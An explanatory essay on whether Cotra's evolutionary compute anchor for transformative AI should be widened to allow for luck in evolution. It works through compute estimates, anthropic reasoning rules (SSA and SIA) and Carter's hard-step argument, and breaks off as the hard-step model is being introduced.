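# Should the evolutionary anchor for AI training compute be widened to allow for luck in evolution?

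## The evolutionary anchor and the problem of luck

The evolutionary anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is based on biological evolution, the only process that has produced human intelligence so far. The estimate is the total computation performed by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans, about 1e41 operations (a 1 followed by 41 zeros). Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, introduced the figure.

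The figure comes from a single planet, Earth, which is not a random sample because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to make the estimate. If most planets with the same amount of brain activity never evolve human-level intelligence, then Earth was lucky, and its total understates how much brain activity is usually needed.

These estimates are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Because the quantities span dozens of powers of ten, they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000.

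### What a biological anchor is for

Nobody can measure the compute needed to train a system that does not exist yet, so Cotra treats the human brain as a working example and asks how much computation went into making one. An answer to that question is called a biological anchor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out in its summary of her framework that the answer depends on what counts as the brain's "training", which is unclear. If training means one person's growth to adulthood, a brain running at about 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years) performs 1e24 FLOP. The figure is 17 orders of magnitude larger if training means the whole of animal evolution.

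Cotra uses six anchors. Four of them combine the brain's processing rate with the size of a neural network or of the human genome, and their central estimates lie between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP. The evolutionary anchor gives the highest compute estimate of the six and carries only 10% of the weight in her full forecast, but many readers value it as an upper bound. Holden Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the whole method as a way to set bounds. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes the evolutionary figure as a soft upper bound, because if human engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection, they should need no more computation than evolution used. If evolution was lucky, however, that bound may be far too low.

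### Cotra's calculation

The calculation multiplies a length of time by the amount of computation going on at any moment. For the time, Cotra notes that virtually all animals have neurons of some kind, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 1e16 seconds. (The exact conversion is 1.9e16, by own calculation, a label that below marks any figure found in none of the sources.)

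For the computation at a given moment she looks at nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time. *C. elegans*, the nematode that biologists know best, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra credits each worm with about 1e4 FLOP/s. A population of 1e21 then performs 1e25 FLOP every second. Today's 7 billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform nearly as much, about 7e24. But humans have been numerous only very recently, whereas the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. Over the whole period the average ancestor was small and performed very few operations, so she lets the nematode stand for it:

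1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Modern training runs are tiny on this scale. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, which is about two seconds of evolution at Cotra's rate. They take this as a reason to distrust the anchor, since two seconds of worm activity should not be enough to produce a system that can write essays. Cotra makes a similar comparison with AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, but concludes only that engineers already produce some abilities with far less compute than evolution used. This is evidence for treating 1e41 FLOP as a ceiling rather than a best guess.

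### From one number to a distribution

Cotra turns the figure into a probability distribution in two steps. She first gives each input a range instead of a single value, namely the length of the period, the computation in a nematode and the average population. She also includes a factor for how much better or worse machine-learning architectures might be than brains. She then multiplies the result by a second, much wider distribution, a left-skewed log-normal with a median of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude.

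A quantity is log-normal when its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a value 100 times too high is as likely as one 100 times too low. A median of 0 OOM means the multiplier's middle value is 1, so half of the probability lies above evolution's own total and half below. In a symmetric log-normal with a standard deviation of 5 OOM, about two-thirds of the probability falls within 5 OOM of the centre, which here would be between 1e36 and 1e46 FLOP. The left skew stretches the lower tail, so a requirement 12 OOM below the centre is more likely than one 12 OOM above it.

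Cotra based the 5 OOM spread on her beliefs about progress in algorithms, not on biology, and she uses the same spread for the anchor based on a human lifetime. The biological inputs do not widen it much. Independent uncertainties on a logarithmic scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so an uncertainty of 1 OOM in the nematode population would increase the total spread from 5 OOM to only 5.1 (own calculation).

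She does think that engineers could improve on evolution. Population sizes reflect how many animals a habitat can feed, and they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Natural environments also test intelligence noisily, since a clever animal may die of bad luck, and artificial environments could test it cleanly. Both points argue for moving the centre to the left, below 1e41. Cotra leaves it in place, for these reasons:

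- She wanted to keep the report simple, and she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.
- She may have undercounted. The precursors of true neurons might belong in the total, and for the earliest animals it might cost more to simulate the DNA than the nervous system. Leaving the centre alone is, in her word, a "fudge" to make up for this.
- A shift of several OOM would put the anchor below one of her neural-network anchors, whose median is 1e38. That would be odd, because the evolutionary anchor represents the view that training will be *less* efficient than today's methods suggest.
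- Some machine-learning researchers would argue that the task needs substantially more computation than evolution used. She disagrees, but thinks that the distribution should give the possibility real weight.

Luck could fall under the last reason, though it isn't mentioned there, and the other three reasons are unrelated to it. The skew also makes the upper side of the distribution thinner than the lower side, and the true requirement would lie on the upper side if evolution on Earth was lucky.

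### Other estimates of the same run

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) made an earlier estimate, based on insects where Cotra's is based on worms, of how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year. It assumes 1e19 insects, each with the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplies by ten to include all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons alive at a time. The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a realistic model of the cell's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Modelling the cell in many separate compartments adds another 3 to 4 OOM, while a coarse model that lumps neurons together needs 2 to 3 OOM less than the very simple one. The resulting estimate is 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s.

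The inputs give the top of that range but not the bottom. Simulating 1e25 neurons at about 1e10 FLOP/s each, sped up a billion times, takes 1e44 FLOP/s. The least demanding model they describe needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 1e34 FLOP/s (own calculation). The total would be 1e31 only if each neuron needed a thousandth of a FLOP/s. The corrected range is therefore 1e34 to 1e44 FLOP/s. Running for a year at these rates would take between 3e41 and 3e51 FLOP in total, with the simple neuron model at 3e44 (own calculation).

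Cotra's 1e41 is just below this range. The two estimates agree more than the totals suggest, because 1e25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each is the same rate as her 1e25 FLOP/s for worms. Nearly all of the gap comes from the computation assigned to each neuron. Shulman and Bostrom also expect an engineer to need far less than the raw total, because much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. They could not say how large the reduction would be, and thought 5, 10 and 25 OOM were all possible.

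Ege Erdil, who has written several critiques of the anchor, avoided neurons altogether and started from energy. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his reasoning step by step. Earth takes in about 4e24 joules a year from the Sun. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the minimum rises in proportion to temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, Earth's energy could pay for about 1e47 erasures a year. Erdil then scales this down:

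- by 2 to 3 OOM, because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- by 4 to 5 OOM, because physical systems work well above the theoretical minimum;
- by 2 to 3 OOM, because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution;
- by 2 OOM, because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin and not 3.

He settles on 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. His deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the total could be anywhere from 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP (own calculation). The method is appealing because scientists know Earth's energy supply well. Its weakness, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, is that nobody has clearly defined which physical events count as information processing.

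Ahuja and Schmidt therefore replace Landauer's minimum with an observed efficiency. A human body uses a known amount of energy from food and contains a brain of roughly known FLOP/s, which together give the joules per FLOP. The average joule of sunlight surely supported less computing than a joule used by a human body, so this conversion should overestimate the compute. Their upper bounds are 2e40 FLOP based on the whole body's energy use and 6e40 based on the brain's alone. Their best guesses are much lower, about 2e37 and 9e37.

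These bounds deserve some caution. A body that runs on 100 watts and has a brain performing 1e15 FLOP/s gets 1e13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of Earth's whole energy supply would yield about 4e46 FLOP, not 2e40 (own calculation). Other inputs in the model, presumably the small share of sunlight that reaches living things, must account for the missing factor of a million or so, and the bounds are only as reliable as those inputs.

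Without the most detailed neuron models, the estimates range from about 2e37 to 1e45, and 1e41 is a reasonable middle. The exact choice is less important here because a correction for luck multiplies the total for Earth's run, whatever that total is.

The counts based on neurons leave out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collect several estimates of it. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft through all of evolutionary time would add about 5e27 FLOP, and a simulation of the atmosphere about 4e29, both negligible beside 1e41. At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose estimated that simulating every atom in living things and their surroundings would take 1e60 FLOP. The environment starts to matter once it needs as much compute as the brains, which on Cotra's figures means 1e4 FLOP/s for each animal (own calculation).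 That is not much if every worm needs detailed physics. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence copies nature closely, and plausible that a much more abstract one would do better. How much compute the environment needs remains an open question, but it is separate from the question of luck.

### How selection hides luck

Long before Cotra, Hans Moravec and David Chalmers both argued, in outline, that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it before too long. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this argument assumes intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, and that evolution having produced it once, on Earth, may not support that assumption.

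In *Non-hard Intelligence*, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to the human brain. Human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Human-level intelligence evolves only through extraordinary luck, on 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. This figure is meant for contrast, not as an estimate. Because 10^1000 far exceeds the number of planets in the observable universe, taking the second scenario literally requires supposing a universe so much larger that intelligence evolves somewhere anyway.

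The inhabitants of a successful planet see the same thing in both cases. They find that evolution led to them, and they can count their ancestors' neurons and arrive at something like 1e41 FLOP. Nobody on the failed planets makes this estimate, however many of those planets there are. The resulting bias, which more careful counting cannot remove, is called an observation selection effect (or an anthropic selection effect). It arises because a fact can be discovered only where observers exist.

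Shulman and Bostrom warn that if intelligence was hard to evolve, an engineer might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets, and the compute required could rise by many orders of magnitude. Erdil asked whether a forecaster should therefore multiply Cotra's anchor by 1/*p*, where *p*, the success probability, is the chance that one Earth-sized run of evolution produces human-level intelligence. The reason for multiplying is that, if runs are independent, it takes 1/*p* of them on average to get one success.

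If so, the consequences depend entirely on how small *p* is. With a success probability of 1 in 10, the anchor moves from 1e41 to 1e42, a small change compared with a spread of 5 OOM. At 1 in a million, it moves to 1e47, and a symmetric version of Cotra's distribution would give less than about a one in eight chance of a higher value (own calculation). Under Hard Intelligence, it moves by 1,000 OOM and is useless as a ceiling. Erdil worried that the selection effect makes it very difficult to set any lower bound on *p*.

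The luck factor, *L*, is the number of OOM to add to the anchor, and it is distinct from *p*. Multiplying the anchor by 1/*p* sets *L* to the base-10 logarithm of 1/*p*, which is right only if starting again from scratch is the best remedy for a failed run. If a longer or better-designed run would work as well with less compute, *L* is smaller. *L* can also be negative, because Earth's run may have been slower or more wasteful than a typical successful one, in which case 1e41 overstates the compute needed.

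Luck in evolution matters to the anchor only if it affected a step that programmers would have to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom list places where an observation selection effect could hide a rare event, including the origin of life, the first complex cells and even the layout of the Solar System. Programmers do not need to repeat any of these. For example, computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. Luck in the origin of life is therefore no reason to change the anchor, but luck between the first neurons and modern humans would mean the anchor is too low. Neurons themselves are harder to classify, because computer models predict their behavior well but may still miss something that was hard to evolve.

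The answers on offer are far apart. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's own as anything from no change to an increase of 6 OOM, and another suggestion is to leave the centre alone and add about 1 OOM of uncertainty in each direction. To get from the problem to a number, a forecaster has to make these choices, in this order:

1. **Which rule to use for reasoning from one's own existence.** This comes first because it settles how much the biological evidence can matter. Shulman and Bostrom find that one widely held rule favours easy intelligence almost whatever the fossils show, while its main rival leaves the matter to the evidence.
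2. **How lucky Earth was.** Some of the evidence is in the timing of evolution, which may reveal *hard steps*: necessary changes whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. It is less good at revealing *one-chance steps*, branchings that happen quickly and either permit or permanently block later intelligence, so that waiting longer does not help. Other evidence comes from *convergent evolution*, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages, and from the absence of visible aliens.
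3. **How much computation that luck is worth.** This is the step from *p* to *L*.
4. **Whether *L* should move the centre of the distribution or only widen it.** A forecaster who is sure that Earth was lucky has reason to move the centre. One who merely cannot rule it out has a case for a longer upper tail.
5. **What the new distribution does to the forecast.** The evolutionary anchor is one of six, so a large change to it need not mean a large change in the date.

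## Choosing a rule for reasoning from our own existence

The rule one uses for reasoning from one's own existence determines whether the mere fact that humans exist is evidence about the success probability, *p*. Two rules have most of the support. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied these two and a third to the risk of human extinction, and warned that at most one could be correct.

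### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room (1 to 10, or 1 to 1,000) and cannot see or speak to anyone else. One of these people knows this set-up but has not yet seen her room number. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

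Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of the observers who actually exist in some *reference class*, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Whether the coin landed heads or tails, everyone in the class is in a room and doesn't know its number. Her situation is equally likely either way, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Then she learns that her room is one of the first ten. She was certain to learn this if the coin landed heads, but only 10 people in 1,000 would learn it if the coin landed tails, so the odds in favour of heads rise to 100 to 1.

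Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she treats her existence as evidence, and gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers who would be in her situation if it were true. Before she knows her room number, there would be a thousand such people under tails and ten under heads, so she thinks tails is 100 times as likely. Once she knows that she is in one of the first ten rooms, there would be ten people in her situation either way, so her probability for heads returns to 1/2.

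| Probability of heads | Before she knows her room | After she learns it is 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, learning her room number shifts the odds toward heads by a factor of 100. The rules differ only in how much her existence shifts the odds before she learns the number.

Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give an analogy that makes SIA look natural. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory on heads, or 100 random numbers on tails. Someone whose phone rings should suspect tails, because tails made the call 100 times as likely. SIA treats existing like receiving such a call. The analogy is imperfect, since people in a phone directory exist whether or not anyone rings them, and there is no directory of people waiting to exist. Carlsmith's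 Oxford doctoral thesis defending SIA, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), tells a similar story in which God pulls possible people out of a hat. Carlsmith admits that the story relies on suspicious metaphysical assumptions, and prefers to judge the rule by the answers it gives.

SSA grew out of the problem of "freak observers" in cosmology, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom's 2002 book. For any observation, a vast enough universe will probably contain a black hole that emits a brain having it. Every observation then occurs under every theory of a vast universe, so no observation can count against any of these theories. Bostrom's remedy was to reason as if we were randomly selected from all observers. Our observations then favor a theory on which most observers see what we see over one on which only a few freak observers do.

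### What the rules imply about *p*

Carlsmith writes both rules as formulas. For each hypothesis, let *n* be the number of observers in one's own situation and *r* the number in the reference class. Then:

SIA: new weight = old weight × *n*

SSA: new weight = old weight × *n*/*r*

In both cases the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose evolution runs on *M* planets and produces intelligent observers on about *pM* of them, so *n* is proportional to *pM*. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, *r* is also proportional to *pM*. Under SSA, *p* then cancels, so the fact that humans evolved doesn't change the probability of any value of *p*. SIA weights hypotheses by *n* alone, so a hypothesis on which intelligent observers evolve on 1 planet in 10 gains 1,000 times as much weight as one on which they evolve on 1 in 10,000.

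SSA still lets a forecaster learn from facts that her existence did not depend on. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the ability of bats to navigate by sound. Suppose it exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers. Finding it on Earth then makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely relative to the 1% hypothesis. Intelligence is different because any observer would find it on their own planet, however rarely it evolves.

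An example, using this report's own calculations, shows how much the rules differ. Let *x* = log₁₀(1/*p*), the number of OOM by which *p* falls short of 1. Before applying either rule, a forecaster treats every value of *x* from 0 to some maximum *N* as equally likely.

- **Under SSA** the distribution stays flat, with a mean of *N*/2. If she chose *N* = 10, the mean is 5 OOM. If she chose *N* = 1,000, so as to include Hard Intelligence, it is 500 OOM.
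- **Under SIA** she multiplies each value by *p*, which is 10⁻ˣ. The density falls tenfold with every OOM and is close to an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/ln 10, or 0.43 OOM. The median is 0.30 OOM and the 95th percentile is 1.3 OOM. Raising *N* above about 3 makes almost no difference.

If the anchor rises by a factor of 1/*p*, using the SIA median for *p* raises it from 1e41 to 2e41 FLOP, a negligible change in a distribution with a spread of 5 OOM. The SSA answer could be almost anything, because *N* is an arbitrary choice, and even large values of *N* are reasonable to consider. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites work by Sandberg and colleagues that allows more than 200 OOM of uncertainty about how often life begins. Programmers need not repeat the origin of life, but this example shows how wide a reasonable range can be when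 the only known case is our own.

### Finite and infinite universes

The size of the universe can limit the SSA answer even where *N* does not. Both of Carlsmith's formulas start from the fact that at least one observer with our evidence exists. On *M* planets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*, which is close to 1 when *p* is well above 1/*M* and about *pM* when *p* is well below it. Hypotheses on which *p* is far smaller than 1/*M* lose weight because, if they were true, the universe would probably be empty.

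Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, cites an estimate of about 10 billion potentially habitable planets in our galaxy. If the galaxy were the whole universe and evolution ran on every such planet, the SSA distribution would be flat up to about 10 OOM and then fall steeply, with a mean of about 5 OOM. With a hundred billion such galaxies, the mean would be about 11 OOM. Neither result changes if *N* is larger (own calculation).

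This limit disappears in an infinite universe. As long as *p* is above zero, intelligence evolves somewhere, so no hypothesis loses weight for predicting an empty universe, not even Hard Intelligence, at 1 planet in 10^1000. Cosmologists have not settled whether the universe is finite, and the observable part sets only a minimum size. The size of the universe also can't be estimated independently of *p*, because if *p* is tiny, the existence of anyone at all is evidence that the universe is enormous.

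Turchin thinks that we do not need to choose between the rules in a very large universe. Suppose that it contains regions with different physical laws, and that intelligence is common in some regions and rare in others. A random observer is then more likely to live where observers are common, so SSA gives the same answer as SIA. Turchin concludes from this that life probably spreads between stars, since a galaxy where it does could hold 10 billion planets with life instead of one.

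The argument works only for things that differ from region to region, as the frequency of asteroid impacts might. The rarity of workable algorithms for intelligence looks more like a mathematical fact that is the same everywhere. If so, a random observer can't come from a region that is luckier in this respect. That rarity is also the part of *p* that matters most to programmers, so a forecaster who cares about AI still has to choose a rule.

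### Two complications for SIA

SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our own situation, which is not quite the number of intelligent observers. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, there would be many civilisations, but few would appear as late as ours did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA may favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and appears on many but not all planets with life. This somewhat reduces the weight on values of *p* close to 1, so the 0.43 OOM in the example is probably a little too low.

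Simulations make a much larger difference. An advanced civilisation might run computer programs containing conscious observers with experiences just like ours, in far greater numbers than the biological originals. Even if a forecaster initially thinks this is unlikely, applying SIA makes her nearly certain of it, because the hypothesis implies so many observers in her situation.

The number of such observers then depends on how much of the universe's material ends up in computers. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of it, making them more common adds few observers, so SIA stops favouring higher values of *p*. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the material goes unclaimed.

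"Some orders of magnitude" could be ten or more. If one civilisation is enough to fill a galaxy with simulations, and the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, then SIA gives roughly equal support to every value of *p* from 1 down to 1 in 10 billion. The mean of *x* in the example rises from 0.43 to about 5 OOM (own calculation), and it would be higher still if a civilisation spread to other galaxies. Someone who accepts SIA can't easily dismiss this by calling simulations unlikely, because the argument needs only a small probability of them. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the same reasoning favours AI being feasible, because advanced AI would make very large simulated populations easier to produce.

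### The case against SIA

The standard objection is a story by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković called the Presumptuous Philosopher, which Turchin reprints. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many, and the evidence so far is evenly balanced. Before the physicists can run a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people feel that nobody could know this by reasoning alone.

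SIA produces the same kind of confidence when applied to evolution. Shulman and Bostrom imagine biological evidence that makes Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence. Someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not hard. SIA contributes a factor of 10^1000 the other way, so the odds remain 10^976 to 1 against Hard Intelligence (own calculation). Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument", since it overwhelms most starting beliefs whatever the data show. Studying fossils and animal brains would be almost pointless for telling whether evolving intelligence is easy or extremely hard.

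Carlsmith concedes that the Presumptuous Philosopher is a bad result, but thinks defenders of SIA should consider accepting it, partly because SSA leads to equally presumptuous conclusions. Suppose that humanity will number either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and that ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a probability of 10%. Under SSA, with humans as the reference class, a person is 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 200 billion if the total is 200 billion as if it is 200 trillion. Knowing that we are among the first 200 billion therefore raises the probability of the smaller total to about 99% (own calculation). This is the Doomsday Argument, which also leads to a confident view about the world without further investigation.

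Infinite worlds cause a different problem for SIA. If a forecaster gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like her, SIA raises that probability to 1. A reader in the forum thread on *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* replied that the mistake is assigning the initial probability, and that the lesson is not to use infinity carelessly. But the universe might really be infinite. It would then contain infinitely many observers like us whether *p* is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10^1000, so multiplying by *n* would no longer favour either value.

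The usual fix is to count observers per unit of space and time instead of in total. This restores the preference for large *p*, and with it the 0.43 OOM. Carlsmith warns that the density may not converge and can change if the same observers are rearranged. SSA needs a similar fix, because *n*/*r* becomes infinity divided by infinity. He is somewhat reassured that infinities also cause problems for expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, and that few people have abandoned it as a result.

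### The case against SSA

SSA depends on a reference class, and nobody has a good account of how to choose one. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, or ten humans on tails. Under SSA, a human who wakes up in this world should give heads a probability of 1/11 if the reference class includes chimpanzees and 1/2 if it does not. SIA gives 1/11 in either case.

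The same choice determines whether our existence is evidence about *p* under SSA. Suppose the class includes every animal with a nervous system, even on planets where intelligence never evolved. Nearly all its members are then worms and insects, whose numbers hardly depend on *p*. The denominator *r* is therefore roughly constant, *n*/*r* is proportional to *p*, and SSA gives the same answer as SIA (own calculation). So the flat distribution with its arbitrary *N* follows from SSA only if planets without intelligent life contribute few or no members to the class. Shulman meets this condition by applying the rule to planets instead of people. In the version he calls "SSA-civs", one reasons as if Earth were a random sample of the planets with civilisations.

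Bostrom's defence, as Carlsmith reports it, is that reference classes are like the prior probabilities that any statistical reasoning starts from. Reasonable people may differ about them and still agree once the evidence is strong. The comparison helps less here because the existence of humans gives no evidence about *p* under one class and a great deal under another, and further observations of the Earth cannot show which class was right.

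Carlsmith rejects the narrowest possible class, which contains only observers who share exactly one's own evidence. The objection uses another coin toss, in which God creates ten people either way. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue, and on tails all ten get red. Someone who sees that her jacket is red should suspect tails. But if the class contains only people with red jackets, everyone in it sees red on either result, so she learns nothing about the toss.

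*Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?* defends the narrow class by applying the rule before the observer sees her jacket. At that point she has the same evidence as everyone else in a white room, and she can update in the ordinary way when she sees red. This seems right for jackets, but it doesn't help with *p*, because no observer has ever had to learn whether intelligence had evolved on her planet.

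SSA also gives strange answers about physical events. In Carlsmith's oddest case, a boulder is rolling toward a puppy, and the only person in existence resolves to create a trillion more people unless the boulder swerves. If it doesn't swerve, she will be the first of about a trillion people, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. So under SSA, if the reference class includes all these people, she should expect the boulder to swerve. Carlsmith finds a similar problem in SIA, involving copies of a person in sealed rooms, but thinks it less serious because nobody would expect beforehand that the trick would work.

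Another of his examples, adapted from Stuart Armstrong, is closer to the question of failed planets. God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a coin. On heads he kills those in blue, and on tails he kills the one in red. A survivor should think it 10% likely that her jacket is red, and both SIA and SSA give that answer. Now suppose that God tosses the coin first and creates only the people who would have survived. SIA still gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. It is hard to see why her answer should depend on whether the others were killed or never created.

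These cases favor SIA as a general theory, but not decisively. They favor it less for this problem, because SIA's precise answer of 0.43 OOM depends on leaving out simulations and on a disputed way of counting observers in an infinite universe.

Bets do not settle the question either, because how someone should bet depends on her theory of choice and on whose winnings she cares about, as well as on what she believes. Suppose everyone in God's Coin Toss bets ten dollars on tails at even odds before learning her room number. The group wins 1,000 bets half the time and loses only 10 the other half. This seems to support SIA, but a person who thinks heads and tails equally likely would also bet on tails if she cared about the whole group's winnings and knew that the others would choose as she did. Carlsmith makes this point about a related puzzle.

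### Doing without either rule

Some people would rather drop both labels and condition on all the evidence, as in any other inference. The forecaster starts with several models of evolution. She imagines picking a planet at random from those whose inhabitants have worked out how evolution happens, and asks how probable each model makes it that this planet would be just like Earth. She then gives more weight to the models that make this more probable.

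This is a good way to handle details such as the dates of fossils or the abilities of octopuses, but we still choose a rule when we decide which planets the imaginary process picks from. Picking only from planets with intelligent inhabitants is the same as SSA-civs and doesn't change our beliefs about *p*. Picking from all planets with animals would multiply the weight of each model by *p*, as SIA does.

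Full non-indexical conditioning is a stricter attempt to avoid the choice. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a blog post about Grace's thesis, identifies it as the third principle there, and Carlsmith attributes it to Neal. The forecaster conditions on the fact that someone has exactly her memories and observations, and ignores which observer she is. In a universe too small to contain duplicates, the chance that such a person exists rises in proportion to the number of civilisations, so the result matches SIA. In an infinite universe such a person exists whatever *p* is, so her existence is no evidence about *p*, as under SSA. This also brings back the problem of freak observers. Neal deals with it by ignoring worlds that contain exact duplicates, which Carlsmith notes other philosophers have called unjustified.

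Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* also tries to do without Bostrom's reference classes. Carlsmith doubts that any new theory will satisfy everyone, because the answers people like in cases with few observers lead to answers they hate in cases with many. For example, someone who thinks a hypothesis is somewhat more likely if it implies two observers rather than one can't easily deny that it would be far more likely if it implied a trillion.

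### What an undecided forecaster can do

A forecaster who cannot choose between the rules can give each a probability and combine the distributions they produce. Carlsmith does something like this with the Presumptuous Philosopher. Someone who is 90% confident in SIA and 10% in SSA might end up about 90% confident in the theory with more observers, instead of nearly certain. Carlsmith calls this a naive way to handle the uncertainty and does not claim it is correct.

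Averaging the two estimates of *L*, the number of OOM to add to the anchor, is a different operation and gives bad results. The table is based on equal confidence in the two rules and an infinite universe, and it leaves out simulations. It uses the simplest conversion, *L* = log₁₀(1/*p*) (own calculation).

| Maximum *N* (OOM) | Mean under SSA | Mean under SIA | Average of the two means | Median of the combined distribution |
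|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.43 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.43 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.43 | 250 | 2.6 |

With *N* at 1,000, the average is 250 OOM. A value that high is practically impossible under SIA, and under SSA it is no better supported than any other value between 0 and 1,000. The average mostly reflects the arbitrary choice of *N*. Even a forecaster who was 90% confident in SIA would add 50 OOM to the anchor by this method, because of the 10% weight she gives SSA.

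The median of the combined distribution is a better summary, but it is still very sensitive to her confidence in SIA. With *N* at 1,000 and equal confidence, the median is 2.6 OOM. It falls to 0.8 OOM if her confidence in SIA rises to 60%, and increases to 167 OOM if her confidence drops to 40% (own calculation). A single number cannot represent this distribution, because half of the probability lies near zero OOM and the other half is spread over hundreds of OOM.

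It is better to keep the SIA and SSA distributions separate for as long as possible and carry both through to the forecast. Under SIA, biological evidence changes little, and the main uncertainty is whether to take simulations seriously. Under SSA, nearly everything depends on replacing the arbitrary *N* with evidence about how lucky Earth was.

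## Reading the timing of evolution for signs of luck

Every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was, but it could have evolved early or late in the planet's habitable period. Under SSA, our existence alone is no evidence about *p*, but the dates in our evolutionary history can be. Most intelligent species should arrive early if human-level intelligence usually evolves quickly, but if it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable, the few that evolve should tend to arrive late.

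### Carter's coincidence

The physicist Brandon Carter used this idea in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) to argue that civilisations are rare. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce humans. The Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total, which Carter took as the time Earth could support life. He found it strange that the two numbers are so close. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while a star's lifetime depends on the weakness of gravity, and the two are not directly related.

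Carter then considered how long evolution would typically take to produce a scientific civilisation if planets stayed habitable forever. There are three possibilities:

- **Much less than 10 billion years.** We should then have appeared when the Sun was young, and Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay.
- **About 10 billion years.** Two unrelated processes would then have the same timescale by chance. Carter thought this worth considering only if evidence ruled out both alternatives.
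- **Much more than 10 billion years.** Most planets then never produce a civilisation. On the few that do, it has to appear before the star burns out, and there is no reason to expect it very much sooner than that.

Carter accepted the third. Even if the process typically takes, say, a trillion years, any observers will find that it finished in time on their own planet, as it did here in 4 billion, because planets where it did not have no observers. He admitted that the argument was not watertight. Its most doubtful part is that nothing could have delayed our arrival, a claim that geologists have since disputed.

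### The hard-step model

Carter also proposed a simple model of how evolution produces a civilisation. Evolution has to pass through a series of steps, most of which happen so quickly that they can be ignored. The rest are called hard steps, and each has a constant, very small chance of happening in any year.

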